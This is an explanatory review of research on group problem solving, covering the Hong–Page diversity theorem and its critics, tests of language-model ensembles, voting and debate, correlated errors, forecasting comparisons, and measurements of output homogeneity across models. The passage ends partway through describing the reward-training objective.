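Condorcet's voters choose between answers that someone has already given them. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, study groups that have to search for an answer. A problem in their model is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution that is better than all the rest. A problem solver is a rule that starts at any solution and stops at one. Like the cook who keeps trying the neighbouring jar, it stops when it finds nothing better within reach. They make four assumptions:

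1. A solver never stops at a solution worse than the one it started from, and if it starts again where it stopped, it stays there.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best one, at least one solver in the pool would move on from it.
4. One solver has a higher average result than any other.

A group that passes a solution from member to member gets stuck only where every member is stuck. The theorem assumes that all the solvers rank solutions the same way, so it does not apply to differences in values.

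Hong and Page compare two groups of equal size, drawn from the same pool of solvers. The first is drawn at random, with replacement. The second is made up of the best performers from a separate, much larger draw made the same way. They prove that, with probability one, there are sizes for the two draws at which the random group does better than the group of the best performers.

The random group succeeds because of the third assumption. For any wrong solution, some solver would move on from it, and each draw has at least some fixed chance m of picking that solver. The chance that n draws all miss that solver is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. There are only finitely many wrong solutions, so a large enough random group will almost certainly stop only at the best one.

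The group of the best solvers fails because, in a large enough draw, copies of the single best solver fill every place. By the first assumption, a copy that starts where the original stopped stays there, so the group does no better than one solver. By the second assumption, that solver sometimes fails. Hong and Page say that the exact copies are an artefact of the finite version, and that in a more general version the best solvers become similar rather than identical.

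Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions, a to d, in which d is the best:

| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best alone, with an average result of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But any number of copies of solver 1 get stuck at b if they start from a. If solver 2 joins, it moves the group from b to c, and solver 1 then moves it from c to d. Romaniega, the critic whose example this is, says that a group without solver 1 could not outperform it. That is true of finding d, but solvers 2 and 3 together have a higher average result than solver 1, 0.81, because they reach c from a, b or c.

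Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and tried them in turn until none led to a higher value. With steps of up to 12, ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average of 94.5 over 50 trials, and the ten best reached 92.6. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5. The solvers were close in individual ability (in one run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3), so a random group gained variety with little loss of individual skill.

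### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. Solvers can satisfy the third assumption and still move back and forth between two wrong solutions of equal value without ever improving. Ruling out such ties repairs the proof. Thompson thinks the repaired theorem is trivial, because a group that contains every solver in the pool will obviously beat any member who sometimes fails.

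Thompson's main objection to applying the theorem is that its groups can contain many copies of the same solver. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. An employer with six applicants can't hire fifty people. Page had recommended the theorem to firms that choose two hundred employees from thousands, and Hong and Page open with an employer who must choose between the twenty highest scorers and twenty random applicants. Romaniega agrees with Thompson that the theorem doesn't compare groups like these. With the copies removed, it compares roughly the whole pool with its best member.

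This objection is much weaker for AI. As Thompson says, ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, and ten people probably wouldn't. A firm can run its best model fifty times, so the comparison describes a choice firms now face, even though it makes no sense for job applicants. The fit is still imperfect, because the first assumption rules out a second run moving on from where the first one stopped, and a language model may do that when its outputs are sampled randomly.

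Romaniega objects to that assumption for people too, since a competent person given more time would usually improve on an earlier answer. He also constructs a theorem in which the ability group outperforms the diverse group. One member of his diverse group makes the solution worse at one point. When another member reverses the change, this counts as a deadlock under the rules and the search ends. His ability group never makes a solution worse and always finds the best one. He draws no social lesson from this except that the result depends on the assumptions. The ability group isn't uniform either, since for every wrong solution it has a member who can improve on it.

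His two groups differ in whether their members can be trusted to recognize an improvement. That is often a reasonable assumption for code that must pass a set of tests, or for a proof that a program can check. For a policy or an essay, there may be no such test, and one persuasive but mistaken member can lead the group to a worse answer.

The simulation also leaves unclear whether the random groups won because they were diverse or because they were random. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by how many of their three positions differed. Thompson built groups with the maximum score on this measure and found that they did worse than the median random group. She pointed out that randomness often improves algorithms, and suggested that the label "diversity" was arbitrary because the same measure could as easily be called "hostility".

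Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation and concludes from the failure of Thompson's argument that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Thompson's data support him. The diversity measure treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Thompson prints one group of the ten best solvers and one group of ten random solvers, with similar total diversity scores of 120 and 131. But the best ten use only ten different step sizes, while the random ten use nineteen, and three of the best ten have the same three numbers in different orders. The simulation therefore found that its best solvers were alike, whereas in the theorem this similarity follows from the assumptions.

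The finding may not extend far beyond problems with random values. In these problems, the value of one point gives no clue to the value of the next, so there is little expertise to acquire. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, found that the best performers beat diverse groups on smoother problems, where neighbouring solutions have similar values, although a larger pool of search methods can give diverse groups the advantage again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

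The theorem still has defenders. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, thinks Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds her discussion of randomization valuable. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The theorem's lasting lesson is probably the modest one that a solver's value to a group depends on whether it can make progress from the points where the others get stuck, which a test of individual ability doesn't measure.

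### From groups of people to groups of models

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) applies this research to AI, arguing that deep discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. It argues that diverse groups search more widely, keep unpopular hypotheses alive and let some members be cautious while others take risks. It gives the example of peptic ulcers, which most researchers blamed on stomach acid after a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis until decisive evidence for it appeared in 1984.

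Singer and Garzino Demo's central claim about substitution is that "nothing in these mechanisms depends on specifically human features". This is true of the theorems. Hong and Page model solvers as functions and Condorcet models voters as probabilities, and either could describe a person or a program. But while the theorems apply to any group that meets their conditions, they don't show that a particular group does. Singer and Garzino Demo also overstate Hong and Page's result when they describe it as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform expert groups on hard enough problems.

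They describe three ways to make AI agents differ, implicitly ordered by depth. The simplest is random sampling, for example at a higher temperature. The second is perspective, which a persona can supply. For example, one agent might analyse a social crisis as a neoclassical economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest is constitution, meaning different training data or architecture, which they expect to make errors far less likely to coincide.

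Raising a model's temperature can't remove a shared bias from an average, but it can help a search. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing the right step on each run has a better than 99 percent chance of proposing it at least once in 5,000 runs. If a reliable test can pick out that step, the problem is solved, but in a vote among the runs the step will lose because only about five will support it.

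Singer and Garzino Demo don't think it is enough to tell one model to play devil's advocate or criticize its own reasoning. If its training data has a gap, say about a particular chemical interaction, its internal critics will generally have the same gap. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that personas can realize the benefits of diversity without a second model, since an economist and a political theorist played by one model share its gaps too. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different benefits. A persona might suggest a line of search the model would otherwise have missed, which can help even if the persona's errors are strongly correlated with those of the rest of the group. But the same persona may be of very little use for checking whether an answer is true.

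Their argument about self-criticism rests partly on an empirical assumption. They say that a model criticizing itself draws on the same probability distribution that produced the error, but a prompt that asks for criticism changes that distribution, just as a persona does. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one. A model that failed to find the factors of a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and check the result. A critic that runs code or looks something up gains information the first answer lacked. But no internal critic can supply a fact that the model doesn't have and can't obtain.

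The claim about constitution is also a conjecture. Two architectures may process the same text differently and still learn the same mistake from it, as Dietrich and List's result about shared sources suggests. In the ulcer case, models trained on the literature of the 1960s might all have blamed acid, whatever their architecture. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to avoid the friction and delay that disagreement causes among people. That expectation also needs testing, and avoiding these problems would help only if the models had something to disagree about.

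Hong and Page's third assumption applies directly to a mixed group of people and models. If every available model is stuck at the same wrong solution, adding more of them won't help, but adding one person who can improve on that solution will. If some model can already make every improvement the person could, the person adds nothing to the search.

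## Tests of ensembles on questions with right answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can count an ensemble's mistakes. Engineers did this with neural networks long before chatbots existed. In a deep ensemble, they train one design several times from different random seeds and average the predictions. Many parameter settings fit the training examples about equally well, and the seed determines which one a run reaches. Runs therefore tend to agree except where the examples leave the answer open. Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between runs, but not those that every run learned from the same faulty examples.

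Training large language models repeatedly is expensive, so most of the recent tests compare existing models, which differ in data, design, developer and ability all at once.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was about 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Errors were also strongly correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

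Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Each was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. A firm that upgrades every model in its ensemble may therefore get more accurate models whose mistakes are less varied.

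The comparison with random choice doesn't show that models are more alike than people, because wrong options aren't equally tempting. A good examiner bases wrong options on common confusions, and many students will choose them too. Some agreement between the best models may also reflect mistakes in the answer key.

Shared errors can still do harm. The study simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the 20 rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent would have got none.

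### A vote against the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

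Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's failure on these correlated errors. Unequal ability must also have contributed, since the weakest model scored 57.7 percent and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The models averaged about 74.6 percent, and the vote scored almost ten points higher, beating 11 of the 15. The vote would therefore have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

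Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Adding a sixteenth model that lacked the same information would not have helped answer them.

The Colombian result is typical. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of two, three or four from 30 models (31,900 groups) and tested them on a broad multiple-choice exam. In every group, picking the right member to trust on each question would have beaten the best single member. A majority vote beat the best member in only 10 percent of the groups of three. That figure favors the best member, because it was chosen and tested on the same questions. When Kim chose the best member using half the questions and tested on the other half, the vote won in 19 percent of groups.

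The same audit found that common diversity metrics largely measure the models' ability. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time can differ in correctness on at most 20 percent of questions, while two that are each right 60 percent of the time can differ on up to 80 percent. Weaker models therefore tend to look more diverse. One metric, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the group's average error rate.

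Before any adjustment, groups that scored higher on this measure gained less from voting. After a simple adjustment for ability, higher-scoring groups gained more, and after a more flexible adjustment, the relationship nearly vanished. Only shared failure had a consistent effect. Among groups of similar ability, those whose members more often failed the same questions gained less from voting, though the effect was modest and was weaker on hard questions.

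### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote can only return an answer that some model in the ensemble gave. The same is true of a router, a program that sends each question to one model. Both therefore fail on any question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of such questions β, so no vote or router can score above 1 − β. All 67 models in the study missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which makes β 5.2 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, so a perfect router could add 11.2 percentage points.

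The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. Suppose that three models answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

In both groups, each model misses two questions and each pair misses exactly one together, as independent models would on average, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet a perfect router would answer all four questions correctly in group A and three in group B, while a majority vote would get one right in group A and three in group B. The value of a group's variety therefore depends on the method used to combine the answers.

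Joint failures among real models are more common than their pairwise correlations suggest. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2.1 percent of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. The ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar excess in competitive programming.

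The ceiling also depends on the form of the question. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. When 79 such questions were asked without answer options, there were ten that no model answered correctly. With options, some model in a large group can be right by luck, so the 98.4 percent in the Colombian study probably overstates the 15 models' combined knowledge.

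Routers have so far fallen far short of the ceiling. Chen trained several to predict from a question's wording which of 15 models would answer it correctly. The best router scored 90.6 percent and the best single model scored 90.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model used as a router sent every question to the best single model.

No people took part in this study, so it doesn't measure how much a person would raise the ceiling. A good mathematician could presumably solve most of the 17 problems, but a later model might solve them too.

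### Predicting whether a second model will help

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, works out when a weaker model helps a stronger one. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, where it might rescue the stronger one. Let d be the share that only the stronger model gets right, where the weaker one might do damage. The stronger model's lead in accuracy is exactly d − r, so a weaker partner always brings more chances of damage than of rescue. If the combined vote achieves a fraction α of the possible rescues and suffers a fraction γ of the possible damage, then:

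change in accuracy ≈ αr − γd

The approximation ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong, where combining them seldom changes the result. The possible rescues depend on the accuracy p of the stronger model, the accuracy q of the weaker one, and an adjusted correlation φ:

r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ)

Here φ is the correlation between the two models' correctness, divided by the highest correlation their accuracies allow. It is 0 if the models succeed independently, and 1 if the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails.

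Ten models each answered 3,000 exam questions 24 times. When the weaker model of a pair had 40 percent of the vote, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165. The two best models scored 69.0 and 67.9 percent, and their correlation φ was 0.66. For this pair, r was about 7.2 percent and d about 8.3 percent, so the formula predicts a gain of 1.1 points. The actual gain was 1.5. The weakest model scored 46.7 percent. Its correlation with the best model was almost the same, at 0.68, but r was about 4.6 percent and d about 26.9 percent, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.9 points. Judged by correlation alone, the two partners would have seemed about equally good.

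With α and γ fixed at those averages, the formula also ranked pairs fairly well on 98 digital-forensics tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual gains, but less well on 198 graduate-level science questions, with a correlation of 0.51. At this weighting, adding the weaker model raised accuracy for only 20 of the 45 pairs on the exam questions, 11 on the science questions and 7 on the forensics tasks.

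An ensemble does slightly better when its models are chosen for different errors as well as accuracy. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that picks three models from 11 of similar size, using a score that rewards both. Its teams averaged 75.5 percent across seven sets of questions, compared with 74.7 percent for teams of the three most accurate models and about 71.9 percent for random teams. The score gave accuracy far more weight than difference, so the result also supports choosing accurate models first.

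### Choosing among answers, and debate

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, call the difficulty of finding the best answer in a varied set the selection bottleneck. They rate a selector from 0, no better than picking at random, to 1, always picking the best. A varied team then beats repeated use of the best model only if its selector scores above a threshold:

threshold = (best model − team average) / (team's best answer − team average)

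In the Colombian study, the best model scored 90.5 percent, the average was 74.6 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. That puts the threshold at about 0.67, but the majority vote reached only about 0.41. The models disagreed enough for a very good selector to beat the best model, but the majority vote did not.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of language models on 42 tasks by comparing each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus. When model judges picked the best answer from a mixed team, that answer won 81 percent of comparisons. A team of three Opus copies won 51 percent. Majority voting in the mixed team won 50 percent, and blending its answers into one won 18 percent. Model judges scored these comparisons without an answer key. The advantage of selection is probably real, because scores from judges that had taken no part in it showed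 effects in the same direction, but those effects were 53 to 67 percent smaller.

Combining several answers can improve accuracy, but their variety may account for little of the gain. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave one model 200 factual questions. It got 46.5 percent right alone and 62.0 percent when shown answers from three strong models. With only one of those answers, it got 55.3 percent, and with that answer repeated three times, 58.7 percent. More than half of the gain therefore came from seeing one good answer. Showing three different answers added 6.7 points over showing one answer once, or 3.3 points over repeating it. Three answers from weaker models lowered the score to 41.5 percent.

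In multi-agent debate, several models, or several runs of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Earlier research that Kim reviews found that debate does not reliably beat simpler ways of combining answers unless researchers tune it carefully, and that voting can account for much of its gain. Maryanskyy and colleagues also cite a finding that models tend to favor their own previous answers, which makes it harder for a good argument to change the outcome.

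Personas can give the debaters different roles. Testing whether the roles help requires comparing the debate with a vote among the same number of plain runs of the same model. None of these studies makes that comparison, so they provide no evidence that persona-based debate does better than repeated sampling.

### Several voices in one model

The best evidence for variety within one model comes from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared two reasoning models with ordinary models on 8,262 problems and used another language model to label the working. Even at equal length, the reasoning models' working more often contained self-posed questions with answers and shifts in perspective. In one chemistry solution, the labelling model identified five distinct voices, including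 a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

In a small reasoning model, the researchers then found an internal pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Weakening the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

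This is a serious objection to the view that a single model gains nothing from arguing with itself. But the intervention also made the model check its work more often, so part of the gain may come from that checking rather than from variety. A wider search also helps in Countdown because simple arithmetic is enough to verify an answer. The experiment doesn't show that the voices would make different errors about a fact the model had learned wrongly. In the Colombian study, which mostly tested knowledge, the two models labelled as reasoning models averaged 70 percent and the others 75 percent, but two models are too few to support a conclusion.

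### Comparing the sources of variety

Few of these tests hold both model ability and the amount of computation constant. An ensemble that uses 15 answers should have some advantage over a single answer, and one that includes weak models starts at a disadvantage.

| Source of variety | Comparison | Change in accuracy | Same ability? | Same number of answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling at temperature 1 | 24 answers against one, ten models (Ali) | +2.9 to +10.9 points on exam questions | Yes | No |
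| Different models | Three models against three runs of the best one (Chen) | +2.7 points | Roughly | Yes |
| Models chosen for different errors | Three such models against the three most accurate (*Which Models Work Well Together?*) | +0.8 points | Roughly | Yes |
| A second model | Two models' votes against the better one's (Ali) | Gains for 20 of 45 pairs on exam questions | No | No |
| Many models | 15 models against the best one (Manrique and colleagues) | −6.2 points | No | No |

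Random sampling gives the largest gains in the table, but it uses 24 answers and is compared with a single answer. It can also make results worse where a model is usually wrong. On the forensics tasks, voting lowered the scores of three of Ali's ten models, one of them from 15.3 to 13.8 percent.

Chen's comparison is the fairest test of model families. Both sides had three answers, and the mixed team came from six models of similar accuracy. Correctness was much less correlated between these models (0.42) than between runs of the best one (0.80). The mixed team did better in all 60 ways of dividing the data, by 1 to 5 points. On mathematics problems, where the models were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. The same number of answers can also cost different amounts, since models differ in price and in how much they write.

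None of these studies includes a comparable test of training seeds, and the ten-seed runs in *PolyPythias* were of very small models.

When the models can be tested in advance, one strong model is usually the best choice, and a second is worth adding if it is nearly as good and fails on different questions. A majority vote makes more sense when it isn't clear which model is best. Almost all of these tests compare models with other models, so they provide little evidence about how people would compare.

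### Forecasts by people and models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from 12 models with those from a tournament of 925 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 31 yes-or-no questions from the tournament. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The median of the models' forecasts scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

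This "silicon crowd" came close to the human one, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable gap. The result also doesn't show that the models' variety was responsible. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd, though that lead is uncertain for the same reason. The models also leaned the same way, toward yes, with an average forecast of 57 percent when only 45 percent of the answers were yes.

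In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the human median and let it revise its forecast, which improved its score from 0.17 to 0.14. Averaging GPT-4's forecast with the human median did better still, at 0.13. The human crowd therefore had information that the model lacked, though some of it may have been later news, since the crowd had had more time before the researchers collected these forecasts.

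*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used a larger set of 568 Metaculus questions and one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the human community scored 0.08. The models had only the question and its background, whereas the community could follow the news and revise its forecasts. Models have also improved since, so the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

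The more lasting finding is that the models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 between pairs, or 0.77 on average. By the formula for correlated advisers, three such models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. At the same correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than 1.3 independent ones. Even that limit is too high, because the formula assumes errors that average zero, and all three models overestimated the chance of a yes.

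Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. But the human figures come from earlier research, not from these questions. Also, each error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and everyone forecasting a question shares its outcome. Someone who always says 50 percent and someone who always says 60 percent would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The shared outcomes alone would therefore produce some correlation among people answering the same 568 questions, perhaps well above 0.3.

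Neither forecasting study measured the correlation between individual people's errors on its own questions, so neither can show that human crowds are more independent than groups of models. Some evidence also suggests that people and models share biases. Before ChatGPT appeared, the Metaculus community tended to make its largest errors on the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five subjects. A fair test would collect individual forecasts from people and models on the same day, with the same information, and compare pairs of similar accuracy.

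## Measurements of variety in open-ended answers

When a prompt has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time, researchers can't count errors, so they measure how similar the answers are to one another. The largest such studies compare models with other models, not with human writers given the same task.

### Two clusters or one favourite

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. Its researchers chose 100 of them and sent each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

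The average cosine similarity across all pairs of a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of answers from two different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another company's model added little variety. Some models also shared wording. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

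Another test pooled all 25 models' answers to a request and picked out the 50 most alike. If each model's answers were distinct from the other models' answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

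Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this test with 15 newer models and found many clusters instead of two. In their data, a two-dimensional map kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings. When they kept far more of it, one clustering method found between 22 and 41 clusters for each of 12 topics, and two other methods never found fewer than four. A language model then labelled the metaphors for time in 750 answers, some of which contained several. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent.

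The "two clusters" are one common metaphor, the river, and many rare alternatives. Among the newer answers that offered only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so the results for time overstate how repetitive models are in general.

The original study compared its similarity scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which is a weak test because any writer who kept to the subject would score higher. A stricter test compares them with scores for different ideas on the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pass the 0.8 threshold, so the effect is smaller. The eight-model result is harder to interpret. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25, but nobody has worked out what the number would be for 25 writers who varied.

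Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might do so nearly as often as the models do. If so, the models would be repeating a human habit rather than narrowing human expression.

### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Each of 105 models answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer 95 percent of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80 percent of the answers. When asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

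For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first example that each of a group of American undergraduates had listed around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

| Category | Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of students' first answers |
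|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

Each model answered eight times and each student once, so Parikh also gave every model a single vote. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' votes were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, and the students' answers were as varied as 8.9. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so this isn't a matched experiment. But they were also a narrow group, and a broader human sample would probably give more varied answers.

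Models that don't give the most common answer to an open-ended question tend to give the second most common one. When asked to name a condiment, most models answered ketchup, and 91 percent of the remaining answers were mustard. An ensemble can therefore include models that differ from the majority and still produce only two answers.

The models do differ in how conventional they are. Thirty-two percent of the answers from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, were unique to it, while 27 models gave no unique answers. In a sample of 22 of Phi-4's unusual answers, 15 were valid, and most of the others didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more common answers when they wrote out their reasoning first.

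### Change over time and across countries

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the Hivemind study's 100 requests and the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an object such as a shoe. They compared only models that came from different providers and had similar release dates. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

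Both declines held however the researchers chose models to represent each provider. But the larger one was measured on ten objects using embeddings of whole lists, so it may partly reflect newer models laying out their lists more similarly. Parikh's exact-match data are more mixed. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen became more conventional over successive releases, but several recent Claude models from Anthropic became less so. Once he separated small models from large ones, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

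Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found the opposite trend in epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a model's answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy or the Berlin Wall. Programs split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims that implied each other. The diversity score is the number of different claims that would give the same variety if all were equally common. In three of the four model families, the score generally rose from one release to the next.

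Every model still scored below an ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic averaged 3,110, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. The method of equalizing the samples probably understates the gap. But the measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so invented facts would raise a model's score.

The two trends are compatible because Patel and colleagues measured differences between models, while Wright and colleagues measured the range of answers within each one. Every model could give a wider range of answers than its predecessor while all of them gave the same range. A user might then get more variety from one assistant than before, but gain less from consulting two others.

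Within the model families that Wright and colleagues tested, smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Letting a model read web pages before answering also increased variety, and it did so more for American topics than for those of most other countries. The researchers ran the searches from the United States, and the gain was larger where the search returned more varied pages.

They also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none. The prompts were in English, so this doesn't show what a model would write in Hindi or Arabic. But the result does mean that a model's claims can become more varied overall and still leave out much of what people in a country have written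 about it.

### Where the favourites come from

The simplest explanation for convergence is that developers train their models on much the same text. This is hard to test with commercial models because their makers keep the training data secret. Developers also train on text that other models wrote, which could spread one model's tendencies to the rest.

Experiments show that models favour some answers even before post-training. Fortier and colleagues asked three models without post-training, from different organizations, to complete the sentence "time is". A plain prompt produced varied metaphors, from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with the cheerful opening of a typical chatbot reply, Meta's Llama compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, and the other two compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language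 to a bridge.

Word frequency in the training text explains only part of this. Models do tend to give common words more often, but their favourite answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in English text than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, their favourites would have averaged 12 percent of answers instead of 63 percent.

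Parikh tested saved copies of an open model, OLMo 3.1, from each stage of its training. The share of its answers that matched the other models' favourites rose from 23 percent after pretraining to 54 percent after the imitation stage of post-training, and was 58 and 57 percent after the two later stages. Part of the jump after imitation comes from learning to answer the question at all. The pretrained model already gave the common favourite the highest probability among about six leading candidates in 68 percent of categories. For these answers, imitation mostly brought out an existing preference.

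Imitation can also give a model a new favourite answer. When asked to pick a word, the pretrained OLMo never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after the imitation stage it chose it 14 percent of the time. The imitation data included simulated uses of a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh found only a correlation and doesn't claim that this caused the change.

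Imitation does not necessarily reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match, and that training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

### How reward training sharpens a distribution

The later stages of post-training reward a model for good answers, and the reward often comes from human ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer typical text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since probable text can also be clearer and the pairs were matched only on correctness. Measuring the ratings more accurately won't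 remove the preference, whatever its cause, because it is in the ratings themselves.

Reward training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model gives answer y the probability p(y), the trained model gives it q(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y). Training then tries to maximize

average of r(y) − β × average of log(q(y)/p(y))

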